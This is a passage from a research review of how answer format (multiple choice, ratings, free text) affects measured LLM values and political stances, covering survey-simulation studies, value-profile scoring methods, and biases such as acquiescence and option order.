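*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest comparison, with 32 million simulated answers. It compares eight ways of getting a survey answer from a model, using ten openly available models or model settings with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to predict real people's answers from descriptions of their age, party, religion and so on. Three of the four datasets cover votes in the American election of 2016 (4,270 people) and the German elections of 2017 (1,976) and 2025 (6,771). The fourth contains 500 Americans' answers to seven questions on social change. The 2025 election matters because its results are unlikely to have been in the models'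 training data.

Three of the eight methods take the answer from the model's next-token probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Others have the model either output an option, with or without giving reasons first, or estimate a probability for each option. In the free-text methods, the model writes an answer without seeing the options, then classifies that answer.

The team measured accuracy for individuals by macro F1, where higher is better. For groups such as women or the residents of one state, they measured the distance between predicted and actual answers, where lower is better. The table shows how three methods differ from the simplest one, which uses the probabilities of the first token.

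| | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals: option only | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015 |
| Individuals: reasons, then option | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.196 | +0.052 |
| Individuals: free text, then classified | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 |
| Groups: option only | +0.045 | −0.165 | −0.287 | +0.012 |
| Groups: reasons, then option | +0.061 | −0.197 | −0.312 | −0.010 |
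| Groups: free text, then classified | +0.072 | −0.174 | −0.306 | −0.001 |

Free text predicted individual votes slightly less accurately than a bare option did, but it was slightly better on the attitude questions. For groups, it did better on three datasets and worse on one. Giving reasons before choosing an option beat free text on all four datasets for both individuals and groups, though by small margins. Bravansky and colleagues found the same order for GPT-4o. Asking the model for a probability for each option gave the best group-level results overall.

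The differences among these three methods are small compared with the gap between them and the first-token method on the German votes. A study that finds free text better than "multiple choice" may therefore have shown only that it is better than reading first-token probabilities. Among the larger models, bare options and classified free text were also about equally stable when the options were reordered or relabelled, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.76, compared with 0.27 for first-token probabilities.

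Ahnert and colleagues don't confirm that free text matches people better, and they recommend first trying methods that restrict the output, partly because those methods need far less computing. They don't refute Kabir and colleagues either. They tell the model that it is a political scientist predicting an answer, whereas Kabir and colleagues have it answer as the person. The data Ahnert and colleagues use are also mostly votes, which party and ideology predict well. Neither group asks the model for its own view.

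### Why a closer match doesn't reveal the model's usual stance

A persona prompt tests what a model can produce when told to answer as someone else. A good match with Germans under a German persona shows that the model has some information about Germans and can use it in that format. An extremely conservative, strongly Republican Texan who reported voting for Hillary Clinton was among the cases that Ahnert and colleagues found hardest to predict. A wrong prediction about such a person is not evidence of which candidate the model's own essays would favor.

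Dropping the persona doesn't help much. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that matching survey statistics implies a model can fit one culture at best. Without a persona, a model's answers may well resemble one country's more than another's, but the format that brings them closest to a particular country's isn't necessarily the more faithful one. Suppose 60% of a country's people support a policy and a model opposes it in nearly everything it writes. A format in which the model supports the policy 60% of the time would match those people perfectly but be a worse guide to the model.

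Varied answers can also raise a model's score on measures that compare distributions. If 60% of people say yes, a model that always says yes scores 0.6 on the two-option measure, while one that flips a coin scores 0.9. If the human shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the coin-flipping model would average 0.75, above every score that Bravansky and colleagues report. Free text written for ten different settings may vary more than an option number does, and that alone could make it match human answers more closely.

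A model can also come close to people's average answers without matching how their answers relate to one another. In Libovický's tests, the setup that brought Mistral's averages closest to those of Americans was also the one where the links between its answers were too rigid. On a measure of these links, Mistral was 1.62 away from Americans, while the human populations in the study were 0.64 to 0.95 away from one another. Llama 3 was closer to Americans on this measure but further from them on the averages.

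Free text may have matched Americans better in the study by Kabir and colleagues because the model gradually loses the persona over a page of prose and drifts toward an American default. If so, the match would be informative about the model after all, but only for the United States. Comparing the texts written as a German with American survey answers would test this. If the texts were closer to the American answers than the German persona's multiple-choice answers were, drift would be the likely reason. Kabir and colleagues compare each persona only with its own country.

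The human answers used for comparison also depend on format. People in these surveys mostly chose from fixed options, and the 1979 job survey showed how different answers can be without a list. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in value questionnaires and also set out their priorities in concrete situations, such as family conflicts. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities. A model whose free text differs from survey answers may therefore be doing what people do when they move from a questionnaire to a concrete situation.

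*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* avoids this mismatch by comparing models' free text with text that people wrote, counting how often values such as duty or independence appear in each. This comparison is fairer when the goal is for a model to write like members of a particular culture. Finding the model's usual stance still requires comparing each format with the model's own writing.

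## Comparing whole value profiles across formats

A *value profile* is a list of scores showing how much weight a model's answers give to each of several values, such as security or tradition. Hofstede's dimensions similarly reduce many survey answers to six scores. A model's profile can differ between formats even when its stance stays the same. For example, it might choose an option that supports a ban on street drinking out of respect for the law, then write an essay that defends the ban on grounds of public safety. Answers with different stances can also express the same value, as when two essays on opposite sides of a tax proposal both appeal to fairness.

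### From answers to a profile

Much of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Researchers often measure these values in people with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them.

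*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes the standard scoring, for a version with 57 items and 19 narrower values. Researchers average the ratings for each value, then subtract the respondent's average across all items. If someone's ratings average 5 for benevolence, 3 for power and 4.2 overall, the two scores are +0.8 and −1.2. Adding a point to every rating leaves the profile unchanged, so a general tendency to agree doesn't affect it.

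When a model chooses between two actions, researchers can infer its values only from the labels attached to those actions. In free text, a coder has to identify the values. This is harder than coding a stance because one text can express several values, and can mention a value in order to reject it. *Whose Values?* (2025) criticizes earlier research for assuming that each text has one correct label when the judgment is partly subjective.

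Model coders also vary a lot. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), two people and two models assessed the values in 40 conversations. Chance-corrected agreement with the people was 0.41 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.10 for GPT-5.2. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests a coder that ranks texts against one another instead of rating each separately. Its scores were closer to human ratings than those of four rating-based models on 60% to 79% of texts, so comparing texts may be easier than placing each one on a scale.

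### Short choices and ordered arguments

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compares value profiles from short choices with profiles from long answers. It covers the base and aligned versions of five small models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B. A base model is trained only to continue text, and its aligned version is trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences.

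The choices came from DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas with two possible actions each. Each action has labels from a list of 301 values. In one dilemma, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it has labels such as honesty, courage and empathy, and keeping quiet has self, independence and privacy. The model had to reply with only "Action 1" or "Action 2".

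Nair and Wang scored the values with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games, because counting how often the model picks each value would treat all the values behind an action as equally important to the choice. The values behind each action form a team, and the team behind the chosen action wins. Each value *v* has an estimated strength μ*ᵥ* and an uncertainty σ*ᵥ*, which start at 25 and 8.333. The algorithm models a team's performance as the sum of its members' strengths plus noise. After each choice, it raises the strength estimates for the winning team and lowers them for the losing one, with larger changes when the result was less likely. A value's final μ is its score in the profile, and it is high if the value was on the winning side in many different teams.

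For the long answers, the model had to write exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma. The prompt asked it to start with arguments for the action it agreed with, in an order reflecting "your own value preferences". GPT-4o then split the answer into arguments and assigned values from the same list of 301 to each. A value's score depends on how early it first appears:

*w*(*v*) = −(average over answers containing *v* of *i* / *k*),

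where *i* is the number of the first argument that expresses the value and *k* is the total number of arguments. If honesty first appears in the second of five arguments in one answer and the fourth of five in another, its score is −(0.4 + 0.8)/2 = −0.6. Scores closer to zero indicate a stronger preference.

Nair and Wang found weak correlations between the two profiles, whether the long answers had 5, 10 or 20 arguments. Aligned models were somewhat more consistent than base models. Mistral and OLMo did poorly, which Nair and Wang tentatively attribute to Mistral's simpler alignment training and possible weaknesses in OLMo's training.

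The models also wrote long answers to 63 questions from OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' collection of Pew questions. One question is how important it is for gun owners without children at home to tell visitors with children that there are guns in the house. The answer options have no value labels, so these questions can't provide a choice profile, but they can show how stable the long-answer profiles are. The long-answer profiles were less consistent on these questions than on the everyday dilemmas.

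### Two estimators as well as two formats

The weak correlations don't necessarily mean that the format changed the values the models expressed. Nair and Wang calculated the two profiles in completely different ways, and each method has its own quirks.

TrueSkill's scores depend partly on how many values each action has. Nair and Wang give an example with two successive choices. In the first, an action with five values beats one with two. Their starting strengths add up to 125 and 50, so this result is expected, and honesty's score rises only from 25 to 25.013. In the second, an action with three values beats one with four, and honesty's score rises to 29.465. The second increase is over 300 times the first, mainly because the winning action had fewer values than the other. If a model chose at random, the values that usually appear in shorter lists would end up with higher scores. That part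 of the profile comes from the dataset and has no counterpart in the order of a model's arguments.

The order score has a different weakness in that it ignores how often a value appears. A value that appears in just one answer, in the first of five arguments, gets the best possible score of −0.2, while a value that first appears in the second argument of every answer gets −0.4. With 301 values, many scores may rest on only a few answers.

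The coder's labels add further noise. The prompt told GPT-4o to choose five values for each argument. For a similar task, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared a model's value labels with those of a person and two other models, and the labels generally matched on three or four values. An argument can also express a value it rejects. In one long answer by Qwen2, an argument for avoiding conflict went on to explain why respect and trust matter more.

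The prompts also differ, in that the long-answer prompt explicitly asks for values and the choice prompt doesn't mention them. In a separate test, Nair and Wang added the values behind each action to the choice prompt, and some of the models' choices changed. The choice prompt also always lists acting before not acting, so a model that favors whichever option comes first would get higher scores for the values attached to acting.

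The best evidence about the role of format comes from comparing long answers with one another. Profiles based on five arguments correlated only weakly with those based on 10 or 20, even though the format and scoring were the same. The profiles for 10 and 20 arguments matched better, especially on the everyday dilemmas. Nair and Wang describe the correlations between different lengths of answer as similarly weak to those between multiple-choice and long answers. Since changing the number of arguments can produce a weak correlation, removing the answer options may not be the main reason that multiple-choice and long answers correlate weakly.

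A standard formula shows how much noise can lower a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, researchers will observe about 0.51. Nair and Wang sampled each long answer ten times at temperature 0.9, which gives an estimate of one of these reliabilities. For choices, *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* reports that rankings fitted to some pairwise comparisons predicted others with an accuracy of 62.4% for o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4, where guessing would get 50%. Reliability can therefore vary a lot between models.

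The formula doesn't correct for systematic differences, such as the effect of list length, because they would recur in every repeat. Removing them requires the same estimator for both formats. Researchers could let the model answer each dilemma freely, code which of the two actions it recommends, and feed those recommendations into TrueSkill with the same labels. Apart from noise and coding errors, any remaining difference between the profiles would come from the prompts.

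Nair and Wang found one link between choices and long answers. Models gave more varied arguments for the values they favored in their choices, as measured by how little a compression program could shrink the arguments. However, values that come up in more dilemmas might have more varied arguments for that reason alone.

### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situations

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with 5,144 situations and 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. Twenty configurations use chat models and 15 use base models, all with downloadable weights. Of the situations, 1,360 come from DailyDilemmas, 3,000 concern conflicts over AI policy and deployment, 680 are compact moral choices, and 104 come from ValuePortrait, a set of longer social situations based partly on real user queries. Each situation has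 two ready-made responses, except those from ValuePortrait, which have five.

Every configuration faced each situation in three ways:

- It rated each response separately, on six levels from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- It chose between two responses, once in each order.
- It wrote a short free answer saying what should be done and why, without seeing the responses.

The temperature was zero throughout. Each configuration also filled in a 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

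In one situation, about a divorce, GLM-4.7 Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but a different response won all eight pairwise comparisons. The model's free answer recommended consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control.

Chetvergov and colleagues built value profiles by having a model score every ready-made response and every free answer on each of Schwartz's ten values. Scores are positive if the text supports the value and negative if it opposes it. They then calculated the rank correlation between each configuration's profiles.

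| Profiles compared | Configurations | Median correlation | Range | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating and choice | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 | 14 |
| Rating and free answer | 18 | 0.44 | −0.48 to 0.66 | 14 |
| Choice and free answer | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 | 23 |
| Questionnaire and free answer | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 | 8 |

For the 17 configurations with complete data, the median for ratings and free answers is 0.43. The number of configurations varies because many base models didn't produce usable ratings or choices.

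Achievement ranked last in the average rating profile and ninth in the choice profile, but fourth in the free answers. Universalism ranked second in the questionnaire and ninth in the free answers. Power ranked last in every profile except the ratings, where it was eighth.

With only ten values, one model's correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so most of the individual correlations with free answers are inconclusive. All 23 correlations between choices and free answers are positive, which is more convincing, but the configurations aren't independent because they shared the same situations and scorer. Two profiles that both rank power last but are otherwise unrelated would already have an expected correlation of 0.27. Comparing one model's choices with another model's free answers would show how much of the 0.50 correlation is specific to each model.

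The prompts also ask slightly different questions. The rating prompt asks how similar a response is to the model's "own thoughts", the choice prompt asks what the model "would do or endorse", and the free-answer prompt asks what "should be done".

### Why ratings and choices match so well

It is tempting to read the drop from 0.73 to about 0.45 as the effect of removing the options, but the way the profiles are built explains at least part of it. Suppose a situation has two responses with ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the scorer has given them the lists of value scores **v**₁ and **v**₂. The rating profile for that situation weights each list by how far the response's rating is above or below the average:

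½(*r*₁ − *r*₂)(**v**₁ − **v**₂).

The choice profile is **v**₁ − **v**₂ if the model chose the first response and **v**₂ − **v**₁ if it chose the second. The two profiles point in the same direction if the model chose the response it had rated higher, and in opposite directions if it chose the lower-rated one. This would be true even if the scorer had assigned the values at random.

In three of the four sets of situations, then, the match between the rating and choice profiles shows only whether the model chose what it had rated highly. Chetvergov and colleagues also measured that directly, which is better. Among the ten configurations that passed all their checks for this test, the typical one chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting ties as half.

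The free-answer profile comes from new text that the scorer has to read separately. It reflects which values appear in the answer, while the other two profiles reflect the difference between two ready-made responses. Most sensible answers to a dangerous situation mention safety, so security can score highly in free text even if the ready-made responses never differ on it. The profiles would be more comparable if researchers recorded which ready-made response each free answer was closer to and treated that response as the model's choice.

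### Models prefer their own answers

Chetvergov and colleagues then had each configuration choose between its own free answer and the ready-made responses, again in both orders. A pair scored +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the ready-made response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the reporting criteria preferred their own answers, with average scores from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.790. If the order had never affected the choice, a score of 0.790 would mean that the model chose its own answer about 90% of the time.

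But order had a significant effect in all 18 configurations that qualified for that test. Ten leaned toward the first position and eight toward the second. The strongest lean was in one model that chose the first position about 66% of the time.

The model's preference for its own free-text answer when it has to choose suggests that the answer isn't just an effect of the format. It also suggests that the ready-made responses often leave out the model's preferred recommendation, much as the card in the 1979 job survey left out most of the answers people gave without it.

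But the test doesn't show that the model prefers its own answer because of the values in it. The free answers had to include reasons, while many of the ready-made responses are just short descriptions of an action. A free answer can also combine the best parts of both options, and models may favor text in their own style. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the ready-made responses with another model's free answer, or rewrite the model's own answer as a bare action of the same length as the ready-made responses. If another model's answer were chosen just as often, the result would have little to do with the first model's values.

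### Five ways to score the same text

Chetvergov and colleagues compared five methods of scoring the free answers. In their main method, a model extracts short statements that express a value, then ValueLlama, a model trained for this purpose, determines whether each statement supports or opposes each value. The second method runs the same statements through DeBERTa, a classifier that detects whether a value is present but not whether the statement supports or opposes it. Two others apply DeBERTa directly to the text, one to each sentence separately and the other to the whole text at once. The fifth, FULCRA, predicts scores for all ten values from the complete text.

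| Method | Texts with any value score | Texts with several active values | Same top value as DeBERTa by sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction, then ValueLlama | 53.1% | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| Extraction, then DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.3% | 58.8% |
| DeBERTa by sentence | 97.1% | 1.1% | – |
| DeBERTa on the whole text | 97.1% | 12.6% | 82.2% |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | 32.1% |

The choice of scorer can greatly change a value profile. Universalism ranked second to last across the models when ValueLlama scored the extracted statements, but first when DeBERTa scored the same statements. In a sample of 40 texts chosen to show agreements and strong disagreements, DeBERTa often classified statements about environmental responsibility as universalism while ValueLlama gave the text no score. A third scorer, FULCRA, gave several values almost the same high score, with a typical gap of 0.00024 between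 the top two.

Three people also labelled 200 of the free answers, recording whether each text supported a value, opposed it, mentioned it without a clear direction or didn't contain it. They agreed only moderately on whether a value was present, with a kappa of about 0.41. The team then tested how well three of the methods identified the values that at least two people had found. They measured the probability that a method scores a value that is present higher than one that isn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance. FULCRA scored 0.893, although on only 91 of the texts, extraction with DeBERTa scored 0.784, and the main method scored 0.585.

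The correlations between the value profiles therefore depend on a scorer that did barely better than chance in this check. Chetvergov and colleagues point out that ValueLlama wasn't trained to detect whether a value is present, so the test doesn't quite suit it. They could also have tested it on direction, which the people had labelled. Averaging over thousands of texts removes some random errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent failure to recognize universalism.

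### One text with two profiles

Two scorers can produce different profiles from the same text even when neither misreads it. Suppose a model answers a workplace dilemma with "Report the manager. Nobody should use a senior position to push people around. The team will be safer, and the new hire needs someone on her side." One scorer measures how strongly each value is present, and the other gives a negative score to values opposed in the text.

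| Value | Presence scorer | Signed scorer | Profile from choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Security | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Benevolence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Conformity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Power is the top value for the first scorer and the bottom one for the second. Their two profiles of this single text have a rank correlation of −0.2. If the last column is the model's profile from multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation between formats is perfect with the signed scorer and −0.2 with the presence scorer. Depending on the scorer, a researcher who used only one could conclude that the model expresses the same values in both formats or that the format completely changes them.

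A signed scorer is better than a presence scorer for measuring which values a text favors, provided it can reliably detect whether the text supports or opposes each value. A presence scorer measures only which values the text discusses.

### When the text gives too little evidence

Averages over many texts can hide whether a model expresses the same values in the same situation. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the rating profile and the free-answer profile were for each situation, then subtracted the similarity expected when the situations are shuffled. The difference was positive for all 18 configurations they could test, but small, with a median of 0.070 on a measure where profiles with identical directions score 1.

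They had decided in advance to treat such a result as confirmed only if at least 80% of the data in each of the four sets was usable. None of the 35 configurations met that standard, because the main scorer found no values in almost half of the open-ended answers. A profile of ten zeros has no direction, so it can't be compared with another profile. They sensibly counted these texts as missing rather than neutral. Among the texts they examined were eight in which the main scorer found no values but DeBERTa found a strong one, and all eight explicitly stated a value.

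The data are too incomplete to settle the question. Suppose the scorer can read 53% of a model's answers, and their average similarity to the ratings is 0.3. If the unread answers all matched the ratings perfectly, the overall average would be 0.63. If they were all exactly opposite to the ratings, it would be −0.31. The true average is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a scorer that misses environmental arguments more often than others doesn't leave out answers at random.

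Switching to a scorer with better coverage after seeing the results would have made it easy to pick the scorer that gave the most interesting result. All five methods agreed almost completely on the direction of the effect, so a weak positive link between ratings and free answers seems likely, though its size remains uncertain.

### Strong and weak correlations elsewhere

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares questionnaire profiles with profiles based on the probability a model assigns to value-laden replies to realistic requests. The average rank correlations between the two kinds of profile were 0.31 and 0.28 for two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, roughly 40% of the agreement between profiles from the same kind of method. Because the study measured the probability of prewritten replies instead of coding newly generated text, a failure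 to detect values in free text can't explain the low correlations. Human participants' questionnaire profiles did help predict which replies they would find similar to their own views.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports a much higher figure, an average correlation of 0.874 across ten models between the models' self-ratings on the questionnaire and the similarity scores GPT-4o assigned as a judge. GPT-4o had also helped write the probing questions, and both sets of scores measured similarity to a value. Direct questions about values and a shared scale should make agreement easier than in Nair and Wang's comparison, where one profile came from choices between actions and the other from the order of arguments.

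## Explanations for the gap and how to test them

In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B often agreed with a proposition in multiple choice and disagreed with it in free text, but never the reverse. Gaps between formats have at least six possible explanations. More than one can apply to the same model, and some predict the same pattern, so researchers often need to combine two checks to tell them apart.

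### Agreeing bias

A model that tends to accept whatever statement it sees will pick "agree" on a multiple-choice question, even for propositions it would argue against in an essay. If this tendency explains the gap, answers should flip from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text, whatever the politics of the proposition. The one-way flips fit this explanation but don't prove it, because free text could have its own bias toward disagreement. For example, a model writing an opinion piece may raise objections because simply accepting the proposition would leave it less to say.

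Testing a proposition's negation can show which format is biased. Suppose a model that must take a side agrees with "The rich are too highly taxed" in 70% of its multiple-choice answers and 40% of its free-text answers. The table shows three ways the model could respond to "The rich are not too highly taxed".

| Cause of the gap | Agrees with negation, multiple choice | Agrees with negation, free text | Both versions added up, multiple choice | Both versions added up, free text |
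| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing bias in multiple choice | 60% | 60% | 130% | 100% |
| Disagreeing bias in free text | 30% | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| No general bias, but a different stance | 30% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The last row could describe a model that rejects sweeping claims only when it writes prose. Such a model would reject "Abortion is always justifiable" in free text and accept the negation, so the two shares would still add up to 100%. Neither of the 2024 experiments on the Political Compass negated the propositions in both formats, so we lack this evidence for the models that flipped.

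Evidence from other kinds of questions is mixed. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reports that five models classifying legal texts in English leaned toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The published counts don't support this. A consistent model's shares of "yes" answers to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" should add up to 100%. They add up to 120–130% for four of the models and 98% for GPT-4o, which suggests a lean toward "yes", if anything. The paper compares "no" answers to the second question, which mean that the clause is valid, with answers to a neutral question that mean it is invalid. Even the corrected figures are weak evidence of an agreeing bias, since models may misread the double negative.

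The direction also seems to vary between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes some models as strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire with roughly equal numbers of opposed items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". They estimated a model's bias as

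½(average on regular items + average on reversed items) − midpoint of the scale.

A model that averages 4 out of 5 on both kinds of item has a bias of +1 and no measurable tendency to worry. This bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Some models favored the high end of the scale and others the low end, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the pattern. The items tested personality rather than values, but the results show why researchers should measure the bias separately for each model.

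### No neutral option

A model that would write a balanced essay has to take a side when a multiple-choice question has no neutral option. If this explains the gap, most of the answers that differ will take a side in multiple choice and neither side in the open-ended format, and the gap will shrink when both formats offer a neutral answer.

The lack of a neutral option could explain much of the gap for models that often stay neutral. When Mahajan and colleagues added "equal" and "depends" as answers to abstract questions about values, Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "depends". When they added the same answers to written dilemmas, the Mistral 3 8B models stayed neutral in nearly all of them, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still chose a side. *GYROval* mentions a small check from an earlier benchmark in which five of GPT-4's six free-text answers were balanced.

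The missing neutral option can't explain GPT-3.5's flips by itself, because the free-text prompts demanded a clear stance and fewer than one in ten of its answers took neither side. But it could have contributed. A model with no settled position that is forced to take a side might choose "agree" from a list but raise objections in an essay. Offering a neutral answer for both the original and the negated propositions would show whether the lean toward agreement disappears when the model doesn't have to take a side.

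A neutral option also differs from an option to decline. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) points out that people use a middle category both for moderate agreement and for indecision. It cites survey research in which a middle category made answers more valid on topics where many people are truly neutral, but less valid on polarizing topics. Researchers could therefore offer "neither agree nor disagree" and "I prefer not to answer" as separate options.

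The distinction matters for models that refuse often. In a pilot on abortion for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two model coders labelled 527 of 700 answers from an earlier GPT release as refusals and disagreed about the label for another 28. That left 145 answers with a stance to score. Most of the others were refusals, which a neutral option would represent poorly.

### Option order and labels

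Models may favor an option because of its place in the list or the label in front of it. If so, reversing the list or changing the labels should change the gap, while the open-ended answers stay the same.

An order effect can look exactly like agreeing bias. The multiple-choice prompt quoted at the start of this report runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so a model that favors later options will appear to agree more. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, in the direction expected if models favor later options.

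Negated propositions don't separate the two explanations unless the order varies too. Suppose a model agrees at these rates:

| | "Agree" options last | "Agree" options first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original proposition | 80% | 60% |
| Negated proposition | 60% | 40% |

With the "agree" options last, agreement with the two versions adds up to 140%. Averaging over both orders gives 70% and 50%, or 120% in total, so half of the apparent agreeing bias, the 40-point excess over 100%, came from the order. The corrected estimate of support for the original proposition is the average of 70% and 100% − 50%, or 60%.

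*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) also averages over both directions of a seven-point scale to deal with order effects. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, can automatically reverse the options, change their labels and remove "don't know", so these checks take little extra work.

The effect of option labels should be tested separately. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to 13 small models and varied the task instruction, the option labels, and the wording of the items and persona. In most models, the instruction and the labels affected the answers more than the wording of the items or persona did. Switching from "1–5" to "A–E" shouldn't affect anyone's opinion, so a gap that depends on the labels is weak evidence about values.

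*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these effects. In a yes/no question, the judgment, the word "yes" and its position all change together. Huang asked both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", reversed the order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families at several reasoning settings.

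A simple yes/no test can be misleading, as results from two models show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a lean toward "no". About −0.70 of this came from a pull toward the word "no" and −0.21 from a pull toward the last option. With neutral labels, the model had almost no preference for affirming or rejecting a statement. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned toward the affirmative answer by 0.42. A pull toward the word "no" probably hid this lean in the yes/no version.

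Researchers should therefore also run the original and negated propositions with neutral labels, and include propositions on which the model is divided. Huang found that the biases largely vanished on dilemmas where a model strongly favored one answer, so a test using only such dilemmas will make almost any model look unbiased.

### Genre and task

The gap may come from differences in genre, such as those between an opinion piece, a podcast answer and a short reply. A columnist is expected to argue, while an assistant answering a user may try to be fair to both sides. If genre causes the gap, stances should differ between genres even when none of them offers answer options, and a plain free-text answer should be close to the multiple-choice one. Comparing several genres and a plain answer, all with the same instruction to take a side, would test this.

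Huang's free-text test suggests that removing the answer labels may have little effect when the task stays the same. The models read each dilemma and two possible courses of action, then stated a decision in their own words. Two coder models agreed on a decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses. For the typical model, the free-text decisions correlated at 0.87 with fixed answers averaged over wordings and orders. Most comparisons between formats find much weaker agreement, although a correlation can miss a constant shift toward one side. The models also still saw both alternatives, even without a list of answers.

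*Framing the Narrative*, by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, shows what can happen when the task changes as well. In it, seven open and three closed models answered political items with loaded terms or premises, both on a five-point scale and in short free text. The table gives the average difference in stance between items worded to favor one side and items worded to favor the other. The last row gives the correlation between the two formats' rankings of all ten models by the size of the published effects.

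| | Loaded terms | Loaded premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models, multiple choice | 1.10 points | 0.76 points |
| Open models, free text | 0.66 points | 1.68 points |
| Closed models, multiple choice | 0.51 points | 0.66 points |
| Closed models, free text | 0.31 points | 1.22 points |
| Rank correlation between formats | 0.77 | −0.62 |

Every model moved in the expected direction under both treatments and in both formats, but the size of the effects differed between formats. For loaded terms, largely the same models were most sensitive in both formats. For loaded premises, the ranking was nearly reversed, though with only ten models a correlation of −0.62 could be due to chance. Qwen 3.6 27B, for example, had the largest effect of any model in multiple choice and the second smallest in free text.

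The wording of the prompts is a likely reason for the gap. The two formats ask about loaded terms in similar ways, but they treat premises differently. Multiple choice asks the model to accept or reject a claim such as "Immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers." The free-text version assumes the claim is true and asks, "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that answers this question will explain how, and the coder will read the explanation as support. Asking in free text whether the claim is true would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

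The multiple-choice premises also allow a limited check for a bias toward agreeing. On average, the open models agreed with both the left-leaning and the right-leaning claims in 19.9% of combinations of topic and country, and the closed models did so in 8.7%. These cases accounted for 38.0% of the measured effect of premises in the open models and 16.3% in the closed models. A model could consistently accept both claims because they weren't negations of each other. For example, immigrants could pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and also depress some wages.

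The August 2026 study *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that changing the answer format can reverse how models rank on bias. It tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 360 short scenes that encourage stereotyping. For one scene about a math class, the multiple-choice question is "Who is bad at math?", and the options are the boy, the girl and "undetermined". The scale version asks how far the model agrees that the boy is bad at math, and the open-ended version gives no options. Mistral was the most biased of the three in the multiple-choice format and the least biased in the open-ended one. This change was larger than the effects of reordering the options or asking for reasons.

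The open-ended answers more often said that the question couldn't be settled, which lowered the bias scores. The scale version also changed the task because it used separate statements about the boy and the girl, so a model could agree with both.

These items test for bias rather than values. Half the scenes give the correct answer and half don't contain enough information, so "undetermined" is the right answer for the second half. There is no comparable rule that makes a balanced essay on taxing the rich more correct than a one-sided one. The study also used 158 American survey questions about gender, which are closer to value questions. On these questions, Mistral's answers were the closest to people's in multiple choice and free text but the furthest on the scales. The researchers calculated the scale results differently from the other two, which probably explains part of that reversal.

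### Reasons before the answer

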